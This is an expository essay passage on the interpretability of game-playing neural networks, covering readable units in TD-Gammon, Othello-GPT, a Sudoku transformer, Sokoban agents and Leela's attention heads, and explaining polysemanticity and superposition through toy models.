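Self-taught game networks with apparently readable neurons go back to the early 1990s. Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes networks that learned backgammon from self-play, with a raw description of the board as input. They had at most one hidden layer, of 10 to 40 units, and estimated the probability of winning. The best of them won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, compared with 59.4% for the best network trained on a large database of expert choices.

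Tesauro plotted the weights from the board to two hidden units of the best self-taught backgammon network. In backgammon, players race their pieces around the board and off it. One unit seemed to measure this race. Its weights on Black's pieces were negative and grew steadily along the board, while its weight was positive for black pieces already off the board and negative for white ones.

The steady growth fits this reading well. A player's remaining distance is the sum of the distances of their pieces, so a unit that measures the race needs weights that rise in proportion to distance.

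The other unit seemed to measure Black's chances of a successful attack. It had strong positive weights on white pieces waiting to re-enter the board and on the points Black held in the area where they would enter. It also had positive weights on White's lone pieces and negative weights on points White held in that area.

These readings are based on weights, which are more reliable than covariances in one respect. Each weight connects the unit directly to a place on the board, so the description can't include a piece that merely tends to be present at the same time, as happened with the rooks in AlphaZero. But weights are this easy to interpret only in a layer that takes the board as input. A unit in AlphaZero's twelfth layer has weights from 256 other channels, and those weights are hard to interpret without knowing what the channels respond to.

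Tesauro claimed that the network had apparently solved the "feature discovery" problem, which dated back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. Samuel had designed his program's features with the help of human experts, and he was disappointed that he didn't find a way for the machine to define its own.

The claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Tesauro wrote that a knowledgeable player could interpret some of the structure in the weights, but he showed two units and did not test the effect of removing either. Tesauro (1995) was a little more guarded in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, writing that the patterns "roughly" corresponded to what a knowledge engineer might call useful features.

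The units came from an experimental network with 40 hidden units, which played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon. TD-Gammon, which became famous for its matches against grandmasters, also received Neurogammon's handcrafted features as inputs. A network with those features won 73% of its games against Gammontool, which suggests that the raw-input network hadn't learned everything useful on its own. However, the stronger network also had 80 hidden units and trained for longer, so the features can't account for all of the improvement.

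### Go and Stockfish

Most attempts to explain Go networks explain their moves or evaluations in terms of the stones on the board. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) observes that earlier work on Go had focused on programs' moves rather than the internal computations behind them.

Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, studied how inputs work together to produce a move. The "units" they analyzed are parts of the input, not hidden neurons.

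*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) attributes a network's evaluation to groups of stones and reports how professional players reacted to them. Some of the groups fitted common Go knowledge, but others confused the players, who could not see why one group of three stones should favour White and another Black. This kind of analysis could uncover new Go knowledge without locating it in the network. No published study seems to have examined a strong Go network's hidden units one by one with anything like the three tests.

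Stockfish should be easier to study. Since version 12, released in 2020, its main evaluation has come from a network called NNUE, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes as small enough to run on an ordinary processor at every position in the search. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the network first converts the board into 512 numbers, each between 0 and 127, then passes them through two small hidden layers. A later version of the source code, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, gives layer sizes of 3,072, 15 and 32. A person could examine every unit in the two small layers in an afternoon, but might need longer to understand them.

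Researchers studying NNUE have mostly looked at questions other than what its single neurons respond to. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) trained probes on NNUE's layers and fitted a weighted sum of handcrafted concepts to its evaluations. These methods show what information a layer contains and which concepts best account for the evaluations, but they don't show what single neurons represent.

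Hobbyists have come closer to Tesauro's approach. In *Visualization of a NNUE*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Srdja posted plots of individual neurons' weights for readers to search for patterns. Another contributor plotted only the bishop weights, with negative weights in red and positive ones in blue. A further version reverses the colours for neurons with negative output weights, which lower the score when active. This partly accounts for how the network uses each neuron, but readers can still only guess from the plots what a neuron does, and each guess would need a count of positions and an ablation to support it.

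## Networks in which single components do have a readable job

Labelling a neuron by counting positions and then ablating it is slow by hand. Researchers have automated much of this work for Othello-GPT, the transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves. They found that short rules describe nearly half the neurons in one layer.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that distributed coding is an empirical claim about a particular network, not a principle of connectionism (the approach that explains thinking by networks of simple connected units). Connectionism holds that units pass activation along weighted connections and that learning changes the weights. A network with one unit per item meets both conditions, so connectionism doesn't rule out readable neurons. But because each network has to be examined separately, readable neurons in an Othello network don't show that a chess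 network has any, or the reverse.

### Legal moves in Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and 25 million weights, and it learned to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. Every legal move in these games is equally likely, so the best prediction gives each one the same probability. Othello-GPT's readable neurons are therefore evidence about how a network stores the rules of a game, not about how AlphaZero stores the strategy it learned from self-play.

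Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported rule-like neurons first. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Then they looked for neurons that are active whenever the board contains one of a group of patterns for the same square. They scored each neuron with a measure that is high only if coverage and selectivity are both high:

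F1 = 2 × coverage × selectivity / (coverage + selectivity)

A neuron with 100% selectivity but only 10% coverage scores 0.18. In Othello-GPT, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 across 60,000 positions.

Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Ablating them in layer 7, the last layer, raised the matching move's probability by 15%. The layer 7 neurons match their patterns just as well, but they lower the move's probability, perhaps to keep the probabilities of the legal moves even. Coverage and selectivity can't distinguish a neuron that raises a move's probability from one that lowers it.

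One neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and the opponent has just played A4. This rule relies on what such a move usually captures, so it sometimes assigns B4 or C4 to the wrong player, and later layers then correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count is useful because corner moves are almost never legal early in the game, but checking neurons against a list of board patterns would not reveal that any of them track it.

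### Turning a neuron into a decision tree

Wen and four co-authors automated the search with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions cover 320 facts: whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the player's disc or holds the opponent's disc (192 facts), whether the last move was played there (64), and whether the disc there has just changed colour (64).

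The trees had a depth of four, so each prediction used at most four questions. Each series of answers leads to a group of similar positions, and the tree predicts the average activation over the training positions in that group.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in four positions. Predicting the average, 2, for every position gives a total squared error of 10. If one question separates the first two positions from the last two, the tree predicts 3.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, and the total squared error falls to 1. The score R² is 1 minus the second total divided by the first, or 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

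To get a rule from the tree, one follows the answers that lead to high activations. For example, the answers "C0 is empty", "D1 is the opponent's" and "E2 is the player's" together make C0 a legal move along a diagonal. If several paths through the tree lead to high activations, the full rule joins them with "or".

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had decision trees with an R² above 0.7. Weighted sums of the same facts did worse. A weighted sum can raise its prediction for each condition that holds, but it can't require all of them at once, and a move is legal only if every condition along the line holds. The covariances for AlphaZero's units have a similar weakness because they are calculated for one piece at a time.

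An R² of 0.7 leaves up to 30% of the variation unexplained. To test whether the unexplained part matters, Wen replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when the same neurons were replaced with their average activations, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

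Wen also tested individual rules. For each square, Wen chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly assigned one as the tested pattern and the other as the control. Wen then set the neurons for the tested pattern to zero and compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the control.

The table shows how often the legal move lost nearly all of its original probability, for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block. Counting illegal predictions would miss most of the damage. If eight moves are legal, each starts with a probability of about 12.5%, and one could fall to 2% and still be well above every illegal move.

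| Probability of the legal move after ablation | Tested pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that these neurons do what their rules describe. The tenfold difference in the top row overstates the effect a little, because Wen left out the 12 playable central squares after seeing weaker results there. With all 60 squares included, the figures are 5.8% and 1.5%. Even outside the centre, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same legal moves.

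Wen and co-authors conclude that the remaining neurons in layer 5 probably take part in more distributed computations, or in ones that don't follow rules. A poor score doesn't prove either, because a rule with five conditions needs a deeper tree, and a neuron that responds to a gradual quantity may be easy to describe but hard to predict with four yes-or-no questions.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises the separate worry that the network may be much too large for its task and so have room to memorise many small rules. A network of the same size can learn chess, which has far more possible games.

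### Neurons for forced cells in Sudoku

A Sudoku network provides the cleanest example of single neurons with a readable job. In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If a cell's row already has 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column has 5, 6 and 7, and its box has 9, the cell must be 8. Sudoku players call such a cell a naked single.

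In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a solver program took through 2.7 million puzzles. The model completed 97.5% of new grids correctly. For every neuron in the last MLP and every cell, they compared the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one possible digit with its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most of the differences were close to zero, but 91 of the 3,456 neurons stood out. They cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

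Such a neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, so it does not pick the digit. The earlier layers have already put the correct digit ahead of the other eight in 98.77% of cases.

Suppose the correct digit for a forced cell has a score of 6, the other digits there have 1, and the best digit in some other cell also has 6. If the neuron adds 3 to the score of every digit in the forced cell, the correct digit rises to 9. It is still 5 ahead of the other digits in its cell, but it is now 3 ahead of the best digit in the other cell. These scores, called logits, become probabilities through an exponential function, so a lead of 3 makes the correct digit about 20 times as likely as the other cell's digit. The neuron's label should therefore be "this cell is ready to fill", with no digit specified.

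To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 positions with two forced cells and ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4, which divides its odds by about 90,000, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit for the other forced cell rose by 0.66. Both cells were on the same board in the same run, so a general disruption of the network can't explain the difference.

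(Going by its output weights, a neuron raises the logits in its cell by only 3.00 on average. That figure is probably per unit of activation, which would explain why removing a strongly active neuron has a larger effect.)

These neurons do better on the three tests than any neuron researchers have described in a chess network. However, the solver program that produced the training data has an explicit rule for naked singles and writes down every naked single before trying anything else. To imitate it, the network has to tell forced cells from the rest at every step. Nothing in AlphaZero's training separates one chess concept from another so sharply. Kniazev and Fijalkow also studied only one network, so it isn't known whether another would develop the same neurons.

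### Channels that hold plans in Sokoban

Othello-GPT and the Sudoku transformer both learned from examples. Networks that learn from reward, as AlphaZero does, can also develop readable units. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The best-studied Sokoban networks have three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Unlike AlphaZero's network, they are recurrent, meaning their channels carry values from one step of the game to the next. They run through their layers three times before each move. They learned by trial and error, without a built-in search program or planning method.

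In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans. A probe given the 32 channels at one square predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Adding the surrounding squares improved its predictions very little, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

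They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to steer the network onto the long route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

These directions each mix 32 channels, so they don't show whether single channels are readable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a similar network by eye and could label 75.

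| Type of channel | What a high activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 |
| Player movement | The direction in which the player will leave the square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of these directions | 29 |
| Next action | The player's next move | 8 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, and some boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | No pattern found | 21 |

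The neurons in a box-movement channel, one for each square, are therefore readable too. One might mean "a box on this square will go right".

The network builds a plan by spreading activation through these channels, starting from the boxes and the targets. A path grows square by square in its channel's direction. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase a dead end.

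Single channels in this network are readable, but the plan is distributed over many of them. For example, the network has six channels for boxes moving right, some for pushes in the near future and others for later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the rest from the current view. Doing this to the 59 channels for box, player and combined paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The gap isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels in the same way still cut the share by 41.3%.

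Editing single channels also changed the network's behavior more reliably than using probes. Edits to the box-movement channels changed the chosen action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For player movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan. Assuming that information must be spread over a mixture of units, without examining the individual units, would therefore have led to a worse description of this network. The researchers found the same kinds of channel in four more separately trained networks.

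### Attention heads in Leela

The clearest evidence of readable parts in a strong chess network is about components larger than a neuron. Each attention module in Leela contains several heads, and each head has its own 64 × 64 table of proportions that control how information moves between squares.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela transformer older than BT4, with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each. It had learned from the results of searches by an earlier Leela network. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the transformer solved without search but a weaker Leela network did not.

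In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is good only because it leads to this checkmate. If the network takes the checkmate into account, information about h4 has to reach g6.

Head 12 in layer 12 often passes information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the entry for that connection was the largest of the 4,096 in the head's table. When Jenner and colleagues set only that entry to zero, it did at least as much damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had much less effect.

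They also found heads whose tables resemble the moves of a piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and did the same for the other pieces. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, this was at least as damaging as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads probably also have simpler uses, since a network has to account for how rooks move even when it isn't looking ahead.

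The label "look-ahead head" fits head 12 less well in other kinds of puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by where the moves land. Head 12 matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, and the third move lands elsewhere. When the first two moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

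Jenner and colleagues' selection of puzzles made the head look more important than it would in ordinary puzzles. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before they filtered out the easy ones.

Cruz also found that the head can carry information back from the fifth move, and that it matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Head 17 in the same layer is more active in lines that don't. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

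Even when the head does its job, the network may play a different move, so a correct description of the head is not always enough to predict the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles. Information about the future moves was present and still affected the output. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the last attention module, but the final MLP then replaced it, typically with a quieter move.

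An attention head's importance can change even when the weights stay the same. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated each of Maia-3's 128 heads in turn, at each of 19 values of the network's rating input from 700 to 2500. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by how much its removal affected the move being tested. If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, the average is layer 3.

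For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount across ratings, while deeper heads became more important as the rating rose. Someone who tested Maia-3 only at a rating of 700 could dismiss a deep head that matters a good deal at 2500.

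## Why one neuron comes to serve several features

Short rules describe hundreds of neurons in Othello-GPT, but three chess players gave Leela's neurons low scores for consistency. The usual explanation is that neurons like Leela's are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated features. AlphaZero's unit (5,4,91), which responds to two patterns of pieces, may be an example.

A layer can develop polysemantic neurons in two ways. It may have enough units for all its features but represent each feature by a mixture of units. Or it may represent more features than it has units, so that some features must share units. Only the second case is superposition. According to the online essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers often treat superposition and polysemanticity as synonyms, which has led to confused research proposals. A single rotation of the layer's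 axes can give each feature its own axis in the first case, but not in the second, because there are more features than axes.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer has two units, one holding the number of White's knights, a, and the other the number of White's pawns, b. The next layer only multiplies these values by weights and adds the results. In a position with one knight and three pawns, turning the layer's axes by 45° gives

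u = 0.71a − 0.71b = −1.41

v = 0.71a + 0.71b = 2.83

Both units now respond to both features. If the next layer's weights change to match, it can still recover the two counts, because 0.71u + 0.71v is 1 and 0.71v − 0.71u is 3. The network then computes the same function as before.

If a layer with any number of units computes h = Wx and the next multiplies h by V, you can replace W with OW and V with VOᵀ, where O is any rotation, and the two changes cancel. AlphaZero's penalty on large weights would be the same for both versions, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. A layer like this has no privileged basis, so what a single unit responds to depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

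A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom. In the rotated version, it changes u from −1.41 to 0, so the next layer recovers two knights and two pawns. In the original version, both values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

A network can still get around the ReLU. If it adds 5 to u, the unit's value becomes 3.59, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the 5. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks do this when their hidden units have an adjustable offset and the task doesn't need the ReLU. How strongly a ReLU favours single units therefore depends on how often the units reach zero.

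### Where single units have a special role

AlphaZero applies ReLU to its whole running sum at the end of every layer, so its channels form a privileged basis. Reordering the 256 channels, along with their weights, would not change the network's output, but mixing them generally would.

A transformer's residual stream does not pass through such a function. Attention and MLP modules read from it and add to it through matrices of weights. *ARO* (2026) explains that applying the same rotation to the entire stream and to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves all outputs unchanged. This holds for transformers with a common form of normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that single units become special again if the normalisation also scales each unit by its own factor.

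An MLP applies an activation function to each neuron separately, so its neurons have a privileged basis. The Leela neurons that scored about 2 out of 5 for consistency were MLP neurons, so the freedom to rotate a layer can't explain their low scores.

Training can also favour single units even where the network's function doesn't. Many networks learn with Adam, a version of gradient descent that sets the step size for each weight separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the starting point of a small matrix problem changed Adam's answer by about a third of its size, but changed plain gradient descent's answer only by rounding error. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* reports that a privileged basis emerges in residual streams in practice, and that earlier work attributes it to Adam.

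*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine small language models with different random starting weights and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. If training reliably placed features on single units, the streams should have differed mainly in the order and sign of the units. These experiments didn't use chess networks, but they give little reason to expect single units in Leela's residual stream to be readable.

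### Mixed features in a layer with room to spare

A privileged basis gives a network a reason to align features with neurons, but other pressures can outweigh it. Suppose the strength of an attack is the number of attackers, x, times a score for the exposure of the king, y. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a ReLU network can naturally compute a product from the identity

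xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = 3 attackers and an exposure of y = 2, the product xy is ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)² = 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Neurons that approximate the first square respond to x + y, so they become more active when either the number of attackers or the exposure increases. A researcher who varied one feature at a time might call these neurons polysemantic, although the problem has only two features and the layer may have dozens of neurons.

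The pressure to align features with individual neurons is also weaker when features are rare. Misalignment often causes errors only when two features occur together, and if they seldom do, noise in training may affect alignment more than these errors do.

A neuron might also represent a single feature that the researcher doesn't recognise. A reader of the essay gave the example of someone who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises with temperature and also when two gases mix, so the direction seems to have unrelated meanings. The two patterns of unit (5,4,91) could be related in the same way, since all the pieces in them attack the unit's own square.

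### More features than units

To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues made up data in which they knew every feature. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A feature is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is an adjustable offset for each output. Training minimises

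L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It stands in for how much that feature would help a real network's predictions. S is the sparsity, and a higher S means rarer features.

Without the final ReLU, the network stores the m most important features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain why by splitting the loss, roughly, into two sums:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

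The network's error has two parts. One falls when the network represents another feature. The other is interference, which grows when the directions of features overlap. In a linear network, the interference from an extra feature always adds at least as much error as representing the feature removes.

The ReLU reduces the error from interference because it turns negative interference into zero. With five features and two units, the trained network represented only the two most important features when every feature was always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

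### Three features in two units

A simple example has two neurons and three features, each of which is either 0 or 1. The features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120° apart. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the products gives the reading for that feature.

| Active features | Activations of the two units | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
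|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes all of the error. When two are active, each is read as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the activations are the same as when none are, so no method of reading them could tell the two cases apart.

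These failures matter only when features are active at the same time. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens in half of all inputs.

The network could instead give two features a unit each and always output the third feature's average. When each feature is active 1% of the time, this leaves an average squared error of 0.0099, compared with 0.00015 for the triangle. At 50%, the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two arrangements have equal error when each feature is active exactly a third of the time.

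The third feature's importance also affects whether adding it to the triangle helps. At 1%, adding it helps even if it is only about a hundredth as important as the others. At 20%, it must be at least 35% as important, because it interferes with the others more often.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a related model in which sharing depends on a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare, extreme values. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that sharing can help in that model only when the kurtosis is above 3. A feature that is either present or absent has a kurtosis above 3 if it is present in less than about 21% of inputs. The threshold for sharing depends on the details of the model, so neither 33% nor 21% carries over to chess. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects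 of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove upper and lower bounds on the error in simple networks of this kind. The bounds are tight when features are very rare.

The overlap of 0.5 in the triangle is large because the layer is tiny. Shi and colleagues give a formula for how small the largest overlap between any two directions can be. For 10,000 features in 256 units, this minimum is about 0.06, roughly the typical overlap between random directions in a layer of that size. If 20 unrelated features are active at once, together they typically shift another feature's reading by about 0.28.

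The number of features active at once is therefore a tighter limit than the total number of features. Shi and colleagues report that for one set of weights to read every combination of active features accurately, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise describes superposition as a case in which there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

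### What happens to the neurons

The hidden units in this model have no activation function, so they can be rotated freely. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and kept the best.

When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were active 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while the next three shared the other two neurons in a kind of binary code, with one feature activating the first neuron, another the second, and the third both. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% and below, each feature activated a different one of the ten possible pairs among the five neurons.

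This model only has to reproduce its input, and the ReLU makes that harder. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, to compute each feature's absolute value, which requires a ReLU. The neurons again became polysemantic as features became rarer, and the most important features tended to keep their own neurons longest.

Many of these neurons responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from that main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the neurons were monosemantic. Someone who labels a neuron in a chess network from the ten positions that activate it most could make the same mistake.

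### Does this apply to chess?

Superposition looks likely in chess because there are many tactical patterns, most are absent from most positions, and many are useful when they occur. A network that represented thousands of them imperfectly might well play better than one that represented a few hundred perfectly.

The number of patterns in chess is a poor guide to the number of features in a chess network, because one feature can cover many patterns. For example, a knight, a king and a queen can stand on an otherwise empty board in 1,672 arrangements in which the knight attacks both other pieces. AlphaZero and Leela use the same weights on every square, so one channel could mark "a knight here would attack the king and queen" for all of these arrangements.

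Evidence from real networks supports some parts of the argument. Researchers have used probes to find directions for many chess concepts in AlphaZero, so a chess network can represent concepts as directions. When Lin and colleagues changed the activity of features they extracted from Leela, its move probabilities changed, so at least some of those features affect its play.

The claim that chess networks have more features than units is mostly an assumption. Lin and colleagues take superposition as a premise, citing Elhage and colleagues' toy models and later work, and choose their methods accordingly. Their dictionaries for Leela contain more than 16,000 features per layer, but researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so we can't infer from this how many features Leela has.

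It is also uncertain how rare the features are. The theory depends on how often the network's own features are active, and we don't have a list of those features. We can count how often a knight fork occurs in a database of games, but that count doesn't measure how often the network's features are active.

The toy model also treats features as independent, but chess features are not. White's king can't be on g1 and c1 at once, so a layer could represent the two positions with opposite directions on one unit without interference, even if both are common. Shi and colleagues explain that features which often occur together may need separate directions, or may have overlapping ones that help a network reconstruct both. We therefore can't predict which chess features will share a neuron from rarity alone.

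I think chess networks probably use superposition, because they have so much to learn about uncommon situations. But the low ratings for Leela's neurons don't confirm this, since neurons could mix features and get the same ratings even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sharing by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic because of their random starting weights. Before training, some neuron will happen to respond slightly to a useful feature, and training can strengthen that response. Lecomte shows in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that one neuron may start out as the best match for two unrelated features and keep both, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

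Suppose 256 features are each assigned at random to one of 256 neurons. On average, about 128 pairs of features share a neuron. With 4,096 neurons, about 8 pairs still do. Training may separate some of them, but in a simple autoencoder, two features that push a neuron in opposite directions can stay together. As long as only one is active at a time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so separating them would not reduce the error.

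If two features that share a neuron often occur together, they partly cancel, and training to reduce the resulting error tends to separate them. Accidental sharing, like superposition, is therefore most likely between features that rarely occur together. It also requires something that pushes each feature towards a single neuron, such as noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity. AlphaZero's penalty on squared weights doesn't do this directly, though its ReLUs might.

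The starting weights also matter when neurons are scarce. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gave neurons a negative offset at the start of training, which makes them harder to activate. A large share of them became monosemantic even with fewer neurons than features, without increasing the loss. If the network represents every feature, some neurons must still serve several, but most need not. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly concludes that training can settle on polysemantic neurons even when good performance doesn't require them.

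*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists superposition, rotated features and accident as separate sources of polysemantic neurons. These need different remedies. A wider layer would relieve the shortage of neurons that causes superposition, and different starting weights might prevent the accidental cases, but neither would necessarily align rotated features with single neurons.

We can't determine which explanation is right from the responses of a neuron like (5,4,91). That would require finding the directions of the features, checking whether they overlap, and counting how many features the network can recover from the layer.

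### Why Othello and Sudoku are different

Othello-GPT and the Sudoku transformer have plenty of units for the features they seem to need. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives the width of Othello-GPT's residual stream as 512. The table compares the sizes of three networks with rough counts of the features useful to them. The Othello row leaves out 76 of the 1,036 patterns that Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues counted, because those 76 concern moves to the four central squares, which are occupied from the start.

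| Network | Useful features | Width of residual stream | Neurons per MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 192 facts about squares; 960 patterns that can make a move legal | 512 | 2,048 |
| Sudoku transformer | 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes; 81 for forced cells | 576 | 3,456 |
| Leela-CF | Unknown | 1,024 for each square | 1,536 for each square |

Whether the Sudoku network has more features than units depends on which features are counted. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the network represents whether each digit already appears in each row, column and box. There are 243 such facts, fewer than the 576 units in the residual stream. Together they determine where a digit could still go, since a digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. Counting a separate fact for each digit in each of the 81 cells would instead give 729 features, which would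 suggest superposition.

They confirmed this by comparing the directions for the 729 facts. If each were the sum of three orthogonal directions of equal length, the directions for two cells that shared only a row would have an overlap of 1/3, and those for two cells that shared a row and a box would have an overlap of 2/3. The measured averages were about 0.33 for one shared group and 0.65 for two. The directions overlap because the facts are related, not because the network is short of units. Anyone who counts chess features could likewise mistake combinations of a few features for many separate ones.

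Useful facts in Othello are also common. After 30 moves, 34 of the 64 squares hold discs, and a fact such as "the opponent holds D1" may be true in about a quarter of positions. When features this common share neurons, they interfere with one another often enough to hurt the network's performance.

The rules of both games also suit single neurons, because they require several conditions to hold at once. With three conditions a, b and c, each 0 or 1, a neuron can compute

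ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

which is 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum can't do this, so the result has to come from units with an activation function, and a single neuron is enough. A piece count, by contrast, is a plain sum that any mixture of units can carry.

Two such rules can't easily share a neuron. Suppose a neuron adds up six conditions, three for each rule, and subtracts 2 as before. If each condition holds half the time, independently, then one of the rules is satisfied in 23% of positions. But any three of the six conditions activate the neuron, so it is also active in another 42% of positions, where neither rule is satisfied. (Some Othello neurons do respond to several patterns, but the patterns make the same move legal, so one description covers them.)

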